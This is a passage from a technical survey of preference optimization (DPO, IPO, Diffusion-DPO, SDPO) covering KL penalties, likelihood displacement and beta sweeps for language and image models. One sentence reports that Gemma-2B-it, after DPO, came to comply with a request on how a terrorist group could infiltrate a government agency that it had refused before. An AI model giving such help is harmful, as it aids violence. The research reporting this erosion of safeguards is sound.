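| +0.010 | +0.011 | 0.001 | 2.5 | 0.079 |

The model in the bottom row has become worse at denoising both images, and its errors have changed about twenty times as much as those in the top row. By the rough conversion in the previous section, an increase of 0.010 at every step lowers the winner's ELBO by about 1,500 nats.

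A little algebra shows where the KL penalty went. Let $\delta = \epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the difference between the two networks' predictions on the same noisy image. Expanding the squares gives

$$d_t(x_0) = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 - 2\,\langle \epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}},\,\delta\rangle.$$

The term $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, multiplied by $\lambda_t$, is the KL divergence between the two models' next denoising steps, as in the discussion of D3PO. So each error difference contains a KL penalty. But the loss uses $d_t(x^w)-d_t(x^l)$, so the penalty raises the loss on the winner and lowers it on the loser. If the predictions move equally far on both images, the two penalties cancel. The same happens in D3PO, where each log-ratio contains minus the KL of its step.

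In models with exact probabilities, any probability that the winner and loser together lose must go to other outputs. In the earlier example of the red cube on a blue sphere, if people only compare images A and B, the loss at beta = 1 is lowest when B's log-ratio exceeds A's by 0.5. The KL-regularized solution, with probabilities of 0.561, 0.330 and 0.109 for A, B and C, meets this condition with a KL of 0.052. Probabilities of 0.063, 0.037 and 0.900 give the same loss, but the KL is 2.38 and 90 percent of samples are missing the sphere.

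*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) shows that with a finite dataset, the preference loss can have infinitely many minima, some of which put probability on outputs that nobody compared. Its smallest example has three outputs and two contradictory labels for the first two. The loss is equally low whether the model splits its probability between those two or puts all of it on the third.

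This argument shows what the loss permits, not what training does. Training starts at the reference, and each step pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down with equal strength. If the two could move independently, the result would look like the top row of the table. But they share weights. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. To first order, a small step on the pair changes them in proportion to

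$$\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle \quad\text{(winner)}, \qquad \langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\lVert g_l\rVert^2 \quad\text{(loser)}.$$

If the winner's gradient has length 1, the loser's has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.8, the winner changes by −0.6 and the loser by −2.4. The margin grows by 1.8 while both become less likely. A drift like the one in the bottom row therefore requires a loser whose gradient is larger than the winner's and points in a similar direction.

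If the comparisons linked every possible output of a language model, the overall level of its probabilities would be fixed, because they must sum to one. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves uniqueness of this kind for its own loss when the data can contain everything the reference model can produce. A diffusion model's denoising errors are not constrained this way. Its ELBO is bounded above but not below, so the network can get worse on every image in the dataset at once.

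### One label per pair

If people prefer one sample in a pair 80 percent of the time, the target margin with many labels is $\log(0.8/0.2)/\beta = 1.39/\beta$, or 13.9 nats at beta = 0.1. With one label, the observed preference rate is either 0 or 100 percent. The loss on the pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the margin in the direction of the label. This loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so no finite margin minimizes it at any beta. The same problem often occurs with five labels, since all five agree on the true favourite in about a third of cases.

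Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL constraint weakens as preferences become more deterministic, and vanishes when they are fully deterministic. They add that older methods with a separate reward model are partly protected, because developers regularize that model, which keeps it from reaching the infinite rewards needed to fit deterministic preferences exactly. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

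How much this matters depends on whether the model memorizes individual labels. If it could set the margin of every pair freely, it would send 80 percent of the margins (measured towards the true favourite) to plus infinity and the rest to minus infinity, and the loss would approach zero. If it has to treat all such pairs alike, its lowest possible loss is 0.50, at a margin of $1.39/\beta$. Shared weights thus restore the finite target as long as the model generalizes instead of memorizing. Repeated passes over the same pairs make memorization easier.

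The margin can grow without limit, but it grows more and more slowly. Under plain gradient descent, if the margin stays as sensitive to the weights as it was at the start, reaching a logit of 10 takes about 145 times as many steps as reaching 5. A run of ordinary length therefore stops at a moderate logit, and the margin is that logit divided by beta. This is a good reason to expect beta to affect the final distance even when the loss has no minimum. Adam weakens the slowdown, as described in the previous section.

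In a diffusion model, the margin can grow without limit only through the loser's denoising error, which can rise indefinitely. The winner's error can't fall below zero, so reducing it can add only a finite amount to the margin.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared distance from a fixed target:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb E\Big[\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

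At beta = 0.1, IPO's target for the log-ratio margin is 5 nats, and its loss penalizes overshooting as much as undershooting. With two outputs, a uniform reference and one output always preferred, DPO's optimum gives the preferred output a probability of 100 percent at every beta, while IPO's gives it 62 percent at beta = 1 and 99.3 percent at beta = 0.1. The IPO paper tests both losses on three outputs with a consistent ranking and one label per pair, using 18,000 Adam steps and ten seeds. DPO converged on the top output at every beta, while IPO stayed near the reference when beta was large.

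IPO doesn't stop the winner's and loser's probabilities from moving away from the reference together. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the two probabilities but not how far either is from the reference. The appendix to the IPO paper by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues gives an example with three outputs, one of which never appears in the data, and there IPO also has infinitely many minima.

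In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a ceiling to the DPO margin that depends on the model's uncertainty, and trained Mistral-7B for several epochs. On 22,267 factual questions, the number of wrong answers given with at least 95 percent confidence was up to 35.3 percent lower than with standard DPO, while general reasoning scores held up. This result concerns confidence rather than distance from the reference model, but it suggests that unlimited margins cause problems in practice.

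### Images outside the dataset

The original KL divergence averages over the trained model's own images, but the Diffusion-DPO loss uses only noised images from the dataset, so changes that affect only other images leave the loss the same.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for language models. It replaces the KL penalty with one that sums only the terms for responses in the dataset, which leaves the model free on all other responses. This objective still gives the ordinary DPO loss, because the derivation uses the penalty only at the two responses being compared, where the two penalties have the same slope.

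The two objectives can have very different solutions. If $t$ is the ratio of a response's trained probability to its reference probability, its term in the KL divergence is proportional to $t\log t$, which is lowest, and negative, at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. In a full KL divergence, the terms for other responses offset this negative value. The partial penalty omits those terms, so making the responses in the dataset less likely can reduce it. Pipano and colleagues prove that its solution reduces every response in the dataset to at most 37 percent of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. This doesn't prove that DPO training reaches that solution, because the same loss also follows from the full penalty. We therefore can't determine from the form of the loss which of the two penalties applies.

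Even a true KL penalty may be too weak, according to Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Their argument rests on coverage, meaning how well the data represent what the trained model produces. For data sampled from the reference, they measure it by the average probability ratio over the trained model's samples:

$$C = \mathbb E_{x\sim p(\cdot\mid c)}\left[\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}\right].$$

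The coefficient is 1 when the models are identical, and $C-1$ is twice the chi-squared divergence between them. It limits how far errors in a learned reward can grow. If the reward has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the reference's samples, its average error on the trained model's samples is at most $0.1\sqrt{C}$. For the cube example, and for a model that gives 1 percent of its samples to an image with a reference probability of one in a million, the figures are:

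| Trained model | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient | Largest average reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube example, beta = 1 | 0.052 | 1.12 | 0.11 |
| Cube example, beta = 0.1 | 2.79 | 18.7 | 0.43 |
| 1 percent of samples on a one-in-a-million image | 0.08 | 101 | 1.0 |

The last model has a tiny KL divergence, but the reward could be badly wrong about what it produces.

Huang and colleagues therefore add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The preference loss derived in the usual way from this objective differs from DPO's by one line, which replaces $\log z$, the log of the probability ratio, with $z+\log z$. The method also clips the result. With rewards between 0 and $R$, the solution can raise an output's probability by a factor of at most roughly $1+R/\beta$, whereas KL alone allows $e^{R/\beta}$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these factors are about 11 and 22,000.

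In the cube example at beta = 0.1, the mixed penalty gives image C, without the sphere, a probability of 0.32 instead of 0.97. Much of this drop occurs because the combined penalty is stronger. A KL penalty alone, with beta set to about 0.30 to give the same expected reward, would give C a probability of 0.42. The chi-squared term still helps because it penalizes making a rare image common more heavily than the KL term does.

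A four-output example in the paper shows how gaps in the data interact with generalization. The reference model produces a decent output 50 percent of the time, a poor one 40 percent, and two rare ones 5 percent each. One rare output is excellent and the other is bad, but the dataset happens to include neither, so the learned reward may swap their scores. If it does and beta is 0.1, DPO's solution produces the bad output 94 percent of the time and the decent one 6 percent. The chi-squared version produces the bad output 26 percent of the time and the decent one 72 percent. DPO makes every output in the data less likely, including the preferred ones. In this example, DPO fails when beta is below about 0.22. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction that extends the failure to every beta.

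They also trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and each setting had three seeds:

| Beta | Epochs | DPO win rate | Chi-squared win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
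| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the usual beta of 0.05 and one epoch, DPO and the chi-squared method are indistinguishable. DPO performs far worse at the lower beta, and it also gets worse with more epochs at either beta, which fits the argument about repeated labels. At the same beta, the chi-squared models stayed much closer to the reference in KL, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength.

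The coverage argument is weaker when the pairs come from the model being trained, because the data then include what that model currently produces. The chi-squared guarantee assumes that the data come from the reference model, that the implicit rewards are bounded, and that the trained model is flexible enough to represent the solution.

### The optimum and the route to it

Even with enough data and model capacity, the DPO loss matches the KL-regularized objective only at its minimum, and real training runs stop before reaching it. The equivalence does not guarantee that the intermediate models are solutions for some larger beta, or that they approach the model at the minimum steadily.

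*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tracked response probabilities during training in a toy model with four prompts and ten responses, of which four were winners, four were losers and two never appeared in the preference data. The three-layer network initially gave each winner and loser a probability of 0.12. At first the winners became more likely and the losers less likely, as intended. Later the winners also became less likely, and the probability moved to the two unseen responses.

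Yan and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in the gradients. The gradient with respect to the loser's probability is larger than the winner's by a factor equal to the winner's probability divided by the loser's, so it grows without bound as the loser's probability approaches zero. That explanation depends on the choice of variable, because the gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal in size, and both shrink as the margin grows. Overlapping gradients in a shared network seem a better explanation for the late decline, and Yan and colleagues also mention that winners and losers often share tokens and patterns.

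The effect was mildest when both winners and losers started out likely, the case that represents data sampled from the model itself. In that case, the winners' probability peaked at about 0.6, and little probability moved to the unseen responses.

A developer can respond to this by stopping training early. If the early updates improve the model, it doesn't matter much where later updates would take it. But then the stopping point, along with beta, limits the distance from the reference model.

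### Overoptimization across beta values in language models

The standard description of overoptimization comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained a proxy on its labels and optimized a language model against the proxy. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. It followed the curve $d(a-b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model and $a$ and $b$ are constants.

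Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether DPO, which has no separate reward model, behaves the same way. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR data, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a hinge loss) at seven values of beta each. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support the rise and fall more than the exact formula.

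Beta clearly affected the final KL, which is the best evidence in this literature that it works as a control. But at the same beta, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than the larger ones, and IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO. Runs with loose constraints often did best after a quarter of an epoch and then got worse as KL kept rising. Neither training loss nor implicit reward accuracy predicted the win rate well.

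In more recent work, the direction of the effect is less clear. In Kruzhilov's sweep, KL peaked at an intermediate beta. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou et al., 2026) describes small betas as giving "tighter anchoring to the reference distribution", the opposite of what the KL derivation implies. That description fits runs in which beta mainly scales the gradient. The paper's method gives each pair its own beta between 0.03 and 0.3, with higher values where other language models rate the difference in quality as large and certain. It improved the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for two of four models, compared with one tuned beta for all pairs.

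### Likelihood displacement

Likelihood displacement occurs when the margin grows while the winner becomes less likely. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports it in Llama 3-8B after DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged responses. The average log-probability of winners fell on both training and held-out pairs.

One explanation for the fall in the winners' probability is that some pairs contain nearly identical answers. In one UltraFeedback pair, the loser is a statement that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the winner adds only that he is the protagonist. Before preference training, the gradients of winner and loser had a positive inner product in 71.4 percent of test pairs, so lowering the loser's probability also lowered the winner's. Multiplying the loser's implicit reward by a factor below 1 raised the winners' probability but reduced the margin.

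*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found a related effect after one training step on a single pair. The winner's probability rose, the loser's fell and those of unrelated responses hardly changed, but responses similar in meaning to the winner also became more likely. Over a large dataset, these side effects from different pairs can counteract each other.

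Displacement also occurs in models that take images as input and produce text. *ACPO* (2026) tracked the implicit rewards of such a model under standard DPO. The winner's reward rose at first, then fell markedly after step 1,000, while the loser's fell throughout.

The consequences depend on which responses gain probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a case from Razin and colleagues in which Gemma-2B-it initially refused to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after DPO shifted probability away from refusals.

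A fall in the winner's likelihood doesn't by itself show that a model has gone too far, however. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that developers usually fine-tune the reference on the winners first, so the winners resemble samples from the reference. The average log-ratio of such samples is minus the KL divergence from the reference to the trained model, so it is negative for any model that has changed at all. Any improvement in this setup therefore comes with some fall in the winners' likelihood. In their runs, win rates first improved as that likelihood fell and declined only later.

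### What carries over to image generators

The dependence on the margin carries over exactly to diffusion models, where it is more serious because denoising errors don't have to sum to one. The gradients for a winner and a loser probably overlap too, since both share a prompt and pass through the same network. Researchers have measured rising errors on winners in diffusion models, as the next section describes.

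The reassuring explanation for falling likelihoods applies less well to diffusion models, because it requires a reference that already fits the winners about as well as it can. Plain SD 1.5 has not been trained on the Pick-a-Pic winners unless a recipe adds that step. Its error on them probably has room to fall, so a rise in that error during training is harder to dismiss than a fall in likelihood would be in a language model.

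Coverage is also worse for SD 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic than in the theory, because the data come from other models. An image that SD 1.5 often produces may have no counterpart in the dataset, and the loss then constrains its probability only through the network's generalization from other images. D3PO avoids much of this problem by collecting new pairs from the current model in every epoch, but its loss still depends only on the margin.

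A beta of 0.005 that ruins a summarization model can't be used to judge a beta of 5,000 in an image script, because of the difference in units described earlier. The chi-squared remedy doesn't transfer easily either, because it requires the probability ratio itself rather than its logarithm. In the SD 1.5 example, an ordinary 73 percent preference corresponds to a margin of about 60 nats, and if all of it came from the winner, the winner's ratio would be around $10^{26}$. When the log-ratio is estimated from a single draw of timestep and noise, an error of a few nats would change that ratio by a large factor.

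## What happens to denoising error and divergence during training

A loss that depends only on the margin lets a model get worse at denoising both images of a pair. Fu, Wang and colleagues show in *Diffusion-SDPO* that this happens in ordinary Diffusion-DPO training. They trained SD 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic with the method's official settings, for 2,000 steps of 2,048 pairs, and logged the model's denoising error relative to the reference's. This relative error rose on both winners and losers, but faster on losers, so the margin still widened. HPSv2 and PickScore climbed early in training, then levelled off or declined. Late in the run, the sample images became over-saturated and showed texture artifacts.

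### Rising errors in other models

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors*, logged the denoising error on winners for Wan-VACE, a video model. The winners are real videos, and the losers are the model's own attempts to restore those videos after the researchers add noise. The error on winners rose well above the reference model's, but only late in training.

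The paper attributes the rise to the overlap between gradients described in the previous section. Each loser is an imperfect copy of its winner, so the two gradients probably point in similar directions. The explanation also requires the loser's gradient to be larger, which the paper assumes on the grounds that a pretrained model already fits real videos well. This assumption is less certain, because every noisy video leaves some error that no model can remove.

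*Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong et al., 2025) reports that preference training of video models often collapsed, with grid-like blurring in the output. The denoising errors on the preferred and rejected videos both tend to grow, even though the loss would be equally satisfied if both shrank. The paper's explanation is, in effect, that there are far more ways for a prediction to be wrong than right, especially when the output has many dimensions.

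*ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that could lower its preference loss by increasing the error on losing images, which has no upper limit. The developers added "anchor losses" to preserve the model's basic ability to generate images. *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) reports that the gradient from losing images grows during training. The gradient of a squared error grows with the error, so each update that raises the error on a losing image tends to make the next one stronger.

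Beta does nothing to stop both errors from rising together, because the sigmoid factor responds only to the margin.

### How much weight the loser can have

Fu and colleagues propose a remedy called SDPO, for safeguarded DPO, which reduces the loser's weight when pushing up its error would harm the winner. Let $L_w$ and $L_l$ be the model's errors on the winner and loser, and let $s$ be the weight on the loser. Diffusion-DPO has $s = 1$. Its sigmoid factor multiplies both gradients equally, so it doesn't affect their balance. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

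$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\big(\nabla L_w - s\,\nabla L_l\big),$$

and to first order this changes the winner's error by

$$\Delta L_w \approx -\eta\,\big(\lVert\nabla L_w\rVert^2 - s\,\langle\nabla L_w,\nabla L_l\rangle\big).$$

If the inner product is positive, the largest weight that leaves the winner's error unchanged is

$$s_{\max} = \frac{\lVert\nabla L_w\rVert^2}{\langle\nabla L_w,\nabla L_l\rangle}.$$

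If it is zero or negative, pushing up the loser's error can't raise the winner's to first order, so no limit is needed.

Two other remedies also change this weight. DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues designed for language models, adds a penalty that acts only while the model is worse than the reference on the winner. Liu and colleagues translate it into denoising errors. Without a stray minus sign in the paper, their loss is

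$$-\log\sigma\Big(-k\,\big[d_t(x^w)-d_t(x^l)+a\,\max(0,\,d_t(x^w))\big]\Big),$$

where $k$ contains beta and $a$ is the strength of the penalty. While the penalty acts, the winner's gradient counts $1+a$ times as much as the loser's, so $s = 1/(1+a)$. Du and colleagues instead add an ordinary denoising loss on the winner. Its default weight doubles the winner's share of the gradient, which gives $s = 0.5$.

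In the previous section's example, the winner's gradient had length 1, the loser's had length 2 and the cosine between them was 0.8. The inner product is therefore 1.6, and the limit is $1/1.6 = 0.625$. With the winner's weight fixed at 1, a small step has these effects, in units of $\eta$:

| Rule | Weight on the loser | Change in winner's error | Change in loser's error | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
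| Diffusion-DPO | 1 | +0.60 | +2.40 | +1.80 |
| DPOP with $a = 0.1$, while active | 0.91 | +0.45 | +2.04 | +1.58 |
| Largest safe weight | 0.625 | 0 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Reg-DPO, default setting | 0.5 | −0.20 | +0.40 | +0.60 |
| A tenth of the safe weight | 0.0625 | −0.90 | −1.35 | −0.45 |
| Fine-tuning on winners only | 0 | −1.00 | −1.60 | −0.60 |

A penalty of 0.1, apparently the strength Liu and colleagues use, would slow but not stop the rise in the winner's error here. In their run the penalty kept the winner's error close to or below the reference's, so the conflict between the gradients was probably milder than in this example. The bottom rows show the opposite risk, that if the loser's weight is below 0.25, the step lowers the loser's error more than the winner's and the margin shrinks.

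Computing the limit from the full gradients is expensive. It lengthened a training step from 183 to 314 seconds in Fu and colleagues' test on SD 1.5. They therefore use the prediction errors $e = \epsilon_\theta - \epsilon$, which training computes anyway:

$$s = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\lVert e_w\rVert^2}{\langle e_w,e_l\rangle}, \qquad \text{with } s \text{ capped at } 1.$$

This formula leaves out how strongly the two images' predictions depend on the same network weights, so the slack $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1, has to compensate. For Diffusion-DPO, the paper sets $\mu$ to 0.9 on SD 1.5, 0.6 on SDXL and 0.99 on FLUX.1-dev, a newer model with 12 billion parameters.

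On FLUX.1-dev, the weight was typically about 0.1, so the ratio before the slack was about 10. Since the weight can't exceed 1, the formula without slack would have left Diffusion-DPO unchanged at a typical step, so the protection there comes from tuning $\mu$. Keeping the loser's weight constant throughout training also works fairly well. On SD 1.5, it achieved 63 percent of the full method's gain in PickScore and 71 percent of its gain in HPSv2.

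According to the paper, the guarantee weakens when the loss surface curves strongly, and the estimate of how the gradients align can be noisy or biased. The guarantee also covers only one pair at one noise level. A training step combines 2,048 pairs, so one pair's loser can still harm another pair's winner. Adam also doesn't step exactly along the gradient.

### What the safeguard achieved

With SDPO, the winner's error fell early in training and stayed low. The loser's error fell too, though by less, so the margin still grew. In the example above, this happens for weights between 0.25 and 0.4. On the HPSv2 test prompts, Fu and colleagues report these average scores:

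| Model | SD 1.5: ImageReward | SD 1.5: CLIP score | SDXL: ImageReward | SDXL: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | −0.05 | 34.8 | 0.90 | 38.5 |
| Fine-tuned on winners | 0.66 | 35.9 | 0.85 | 38.1 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.17 | 35.5 | 1.02 | 38.4 |
| DPOP | 0.37 | 35.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Diffusion-DPO with SDPO | 0.62 | 36.0 | 1.03 | 38.8 |

On SD 1.5, SDPO's safeguard raises ImageReward from 0.17 to 0.62, but plain fine-tuning on the winning images alone reaches 0.66. Better models than SD 1.5 produced the Pick-a-Pic images, so SD 1.5 can improve a great deal by imitating the winners. Much of SDPO's gain may come from this imitation.

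SDXL is a better test because training it to imitate the preferred images makes it worse. On SDXL, SDPO's ImageReward is only 0.02 higher than Diffusion-DPO's, and its images beat Diffusion-DPO's in 55 percent of comparisons, averaged over five automatic scores.

The SD 1.5 baseline is also weak. It is the released Diffusion-DPO checkpoint, which scores 21.09 on PickScore for the Pick-a-Pic test prompts. Kang and colleagues retrained Diffusion-DPO and got 21.36, close to the 21.43 that Fu and colleagues report for SDPO. The difference in ImageReward is larger, 0.32 against 0.55. The two groups' evaluations aren't identical, but retraining alone seems to account for some of the gain.

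The paper measures prompt fidelity with GenEval on Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images. The pretrained model scores 0.89, Diffusion-DPO 0.88 and SDPO 0.89, so neither method changes the score much. On DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts, the scores in the same order are 83.72, 83.78 and 84.84.

### Replacing the reference during training

Kang and colleagues start from the opposite criticism, that Diffusion-DPO changes the model too little. They trained SD 1.5 for 1,000 steps with beta at 5,000. They estimated that the model diverged little from the pretrained one, and its images changed only subtly. They call this constrained exploration.

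An earlier version of the paper also tested how accurately trained models rank 5,000 held-out pairs by implicit reward. The released Diffusion-DPO checkpoint gave the preferred image the higher reward 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The checkpoint still beats plain SD 1.5 on all five automatic scores, so its better images can't be explained by an implicit reward that has learned to predict human choices on new pairs.

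To encourage the model to move, Kang and colleagues periodically replaced the reference with the current model. Each replacement resets every margin to zero and every sigmoid factor to one half, which returns the loss gradient to full strength. Replacing the reference every 32 steps made prediction errors explode and ruined the images. As with D3PO's resets, repeated replacements act like a smaller beta, although 32 steps between replacements are probably too few for the full effect.

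One solution is to keep replacing the reference model until its estimated divergence from the pretrained model passes a threshold, then freeze the reference. This limits how far the reference moves, but the trained model can still move beyond the frozen reference.

The complete method also samples the noisiest steps more often, because implicit rewards there are small and inaccurate, and gives them up to twice the usual weight. On SD 1.5, averaged over the five scores, its images beat those of Diffusion-DPO in 67 percent of comparisons on Pick-a-Pic prompts and 70 percent on two other prompt sets. On SDXL the figure is 61 percent. Most of the gain on SD 1.5 is in scores trained on human preferences or ratings. The method wins 72 to 77 percent of comparisons on PickScore, but only 53 to 54 percent on CLIP score.

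Most of the improvement comes from the changing reference. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, it raises ImageReward from 0.32 to 0.58, and adding the changes to noise levels raises it further to 0.65. Without the changing reference, the noise-level changes lower ImageReward from 0.32 to 0.16. The extra weight on noisy steps also multiplies beta, so the effective beta is larger at high noise. The estimated divergence at those steps was smaller with this weighting than with extra sampling alone, as expected if a larger beta restrains the model.

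The threshold also affects the result. In the earlier version of the paper, the complete method's average win rate over plain SD 1.5 was 74.8 percent with a threshold of 0.001, 78.8 percent with 0.005 and 71.5 percent with 0.025, compared with 69.4 percent for standard Diffusion-DPO. Some movement of the reference helps, but too much removes most of the gain.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, reach a similar conclusion by updating the reference gradually, as a moving average of the trained model's weights. When the reference keeps 90 or 99 percent of its old value at each step, PickScore is lower than with a fixed reference. The best result comes at 99.5 percent. The weights in that average are about 200 steps old, compared with an average of 16 steps for a reference replaced every 32 steps. Li and colleagues also use a different loss and set no limit on drift, so the best update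 speed may not carry over, but both experiments suggest that a reference should not follow the trained model too closely.

### What the divergence estimate measures

As described earlier, Kang and colleagues estimate the divergence on winners from the dataset, noised with the forward process $q$, rather than on the trained model's own images. For a model $p_{\mathrm{new}}$ that has moved away from the pretrained model $p_{\mathrm{pre}}$, they first write the divergence as

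$$A = \mathbb E_{q}\,\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{new}}(x_{0:T})}{p_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_{0:T})}$$

and then convert it to

$$B = T\,\mathbb E\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{new}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{pre}})\big],$$

where the KL divergences compare single denoising steps at randomly chosen noise levels.

The two expressions have opposite signs. For any model $p$, $\mathbb E_q\log p = \mathbb E_q\log q - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$. The term $\mathbb E_q\log q$ is the same for both models, so it cancels and leaves $A = -B$. The final formula, $B$, therefore measures the growth in winner error, up to the weighting of the steps.

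The earlier version of the paper attributes negative estimates to approximation error and takes their absolute value. The sign mistake therefore doesn't affect the threshold, but an improvement on the winners counts as divergence just as much as a deterioration does.

If the winners were samples from the pretrained model, and $q$ matched its denoising paths, $B$ would equal $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{pre}}\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{new}})$, the KL divergence in the other direction. This divergence is large when the new model can no longer produce images that the pretrained model produced, and it is less sensitive to new kinds of images that the pretrained model rarely made.

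In the example of the red cube on a blue sphere, the solution at beta = 0.1 puts 97 percent of its samples on image C, which lacks the sphere. The KL divergence from the solution to the reference is 2.79, and from the reference to the solution it is 5.29. With exact likelihoods, each A among the winners adds 7.04 to the total used to compute $B$, and each C subtracts 2.96. If 70 percent of the winners are C and 30 percent are A, the estimate is almost zero, even though the model has changed almost completely.

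Kang and colleagues describe the estimate as a difference between the two models' training losses. If the code averages that loss over the latent, as training scripts often do, the threshold of 0.005 looks small but corresponds to a large KL divergence, about 770 nats by the rough conversion used earlier.

Divergence could be measured more directly by generating images with the trained model, using a sampler that adds noise at each step, and summing $\lambda_t\lVert\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2$ along each path, as in the discussion of D3PO. The average over paths would be the path KL. Neither group reports it, although it requires only one extra network evaluation per denoising step.

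### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two groups seem to disagree about whether Diffusion-DPO moves too much or too little because they judge much the same quantity by different standards. The divergence estimate measures the growth in winner error, which one of the curves in *Diffusion-SDPO* also shows. Kang and colleagues call the movement small compared with a run in which the reference changes every 32 steps. Fu and colleagues call it harmful because any rise in winner error is in the wrong direction. They also trained for twice as long, and the visible damage appeared late. A model could easily show subtle changes after 1,000 steps and artifacts after 2,000.

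The remedies are compatible for a similar reason. SDPO also lets the model move away from the reference, but in a direction that lowers the winner's error. The other group's estimate takes an absolute value, so it counts this movement the same way as harmful movement.

Learning rates are harder to compare. Both papers give a base rate of $10^{-8}$ for SD 1.5. Kang and colleagues' appendix multiplies this by the batch size of 2,048, giving about $2\times10^{-5}$, but the main text of the same version gives $2.048\times10^{-8}$. *Diffusion-SDPO* doesn't mention the multiplication but keeps the official settings, so the actual rates were probably the same. If the actual rate were $10^{-8}$, Adam would move each weight by roughly 0.00002 at most over 2,000 steps, which seems too little to produce the reported damage.

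The multiplication by batch size explains the figure of $10^{-8}$ more simply than a large beta does. Li and colleagues instead take the figure as evidence that large betas force tiny learning rates, but Kruzhilov shows that a large constant factor in the gradient mostly cancels under Adam.

Both groups found that the learning rate can decide the outcome when beta stays the same. With beta at 5,000, Kang and colleagues raised the base rate from $10^{-8}$ to $5\times10^{-8}$. The model collapsed, and its PickScore fell to 19.75, below the 20.66 of plain SD 1.5. Fu and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 186,000 pairs of their own with beta at 1,000:

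| Model | Learning rate | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev before preference training | none | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion-DPO | $10^{-5}$ | −0.78 | 0.23 |
| Diffusion-DPO | $10^{-7}$ | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion-DPO with SDPO | $10^{-5}$ | 1.11 | 0.71 |

At the same beta, Diffusion-DPO destroyed the model's prompt fidelity at one learning rate and left it unchanged at the other. SDPO, which adds a safeguard to Diffusion-DPO, improved prompt fidelity at the rate where Diffusion-DPO destroyed it. The table has no run at a rate in between, such as $10^{-6}$, where Diffusion-DPO might also have improved the model.

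## What happens to images and prompt fidelity when beta is lowered

In a beta sweep, researchers train the same model several times, changing only beta, and compare the resulting images. This is the most direct test of whether beta protects the images, but it takes a lot of compute. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training SDXL at a single beta takes about 336 GPU-hours, so its main sweep of six values took roughly 2,000. That probably explains why few sweeps are published and why many of them appear in appendices, to justify a choice of beta.

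### A plateau and a cliff on Pick-a-Pic

Manujith and colleagues trained SDXL with Diffusion-DPO on the first version of Pick-a-Pic. They kept the learning rate at $10^{-8}$, the batch size at 128 pairs and the limit at 30,000 steps. They then generated images for 500 prompts from the Pick-a-Pic and HPS datasets and averaged three scores:

| Beta | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
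| 500 | 0.2273 | 0.2869 | 0.3628 |
| 1,000 | 0.2314 | 0.2919 | 0.3757 |
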